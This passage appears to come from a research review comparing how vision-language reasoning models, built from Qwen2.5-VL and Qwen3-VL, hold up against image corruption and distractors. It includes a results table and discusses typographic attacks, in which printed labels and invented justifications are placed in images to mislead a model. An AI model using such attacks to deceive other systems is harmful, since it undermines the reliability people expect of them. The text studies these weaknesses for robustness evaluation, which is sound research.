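| OpenVLThinker | 74.1 | 61.8 | 12.3 | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 74.9 | 63.9 | 11.0 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 79.9 | 66.1 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |

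The five reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL lose about as much accuracy as the original when images are corrupted. Qwen3-VL's thinking version scores 5.0 points higher than the Instruct version on clean images but only 2.2 points higher on corrupted ones. It is more robust in the sense that it is more accurate on corrupted images, but corruption lowers its accuracy more. McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial perturbations in models without a hardened encoder.

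Averages like these can hide differences. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad benchmarks contain many questions whose answers hardly change under corruption, and that mild corruption sometimes even raises accuracy. Such questions make any two models look similarly robust. They may partly explain why each reasoning model and its original agreed in 91.1% of cases, on average, on whether a correct answer stayed correct under corruption.

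The models differ more clearly with distractors, which made every reasoning model lose more accuracy than the original model it was paired with. When Sun and colleagues applied ordinary corruption to the same 506 questions, the reasoning models kept a slightly larger share of their accuracy on average than the originals did, so the questions themselves don't explain the disadvantage.

The evidence is still weaker than six consistent comparisons suggest. Five of them share one original model, so a chance good result for Qwen2.5-VL on the distracted images would have widened all five gaps. The remaining gap, between the two Qwen3-VL versions, is 2.8 points, or about 14 questions. Those two versions were also trained separately and received the same open-ended prompt, so comparing them measures the effect of reasoning training, not of switching reasoning on.

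### Recognising irrelevant words and reasoning from them

If a photograph of a cat has the word "goose" printed on it, a reasoning model can read the word, see the whiskers and decide that the label is wrong. A pixel perturbation contains no separate statement for the model to reject. This could explain why longer reasoning had so little effect on the image attacks on Qwen3.5, and why asking early VLMs for more description helped them so much against printed words.

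A model can also treat legible words in an image as evidence when it reasons. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) had models invent justifications for false labels and found that adding these justifications misled models more, on average, than a well-chosen label alone. In one example, the text on a picture of an old-looking Audi explained the car's appearance as a re-imagining of an old design. A model that checks the label against the picture would normally notice that the car looks old, but the added text gives it a reason to discount that clue.

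Whether reasoning helps probably depends on whether the model checks the words or accepts them as fact. Once a model has written that the label identifies the animal, it may reuse that claim, much as models reused old observations in the image-swapping test by Fan and colleagues. But printed words are often correct, so a model that always discounts them would make other errors, for instance on product packaging.

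Sun and colleagues looked for this process in the models' answers. GPT-5 mentioned the added distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its correct ones, and every other model also mentioned it more often when it was wrong. They conclude that distractors enter the reasoning and lead to errors. But a model can mention a distractor without relying on it, for example to dismiss it. MMR1 mentioned distractors more often than any other model built from Qwen2.5-VL, yet lost the least accuracy of the five. Vision-R1 mentioned them as often as the original model, in 19.0% of answers, but lost 4.8 points more accuracy. Deleting the sentences about the distractor from a reasoning chain and asking for the answer again would test whether those sentences caused the error.
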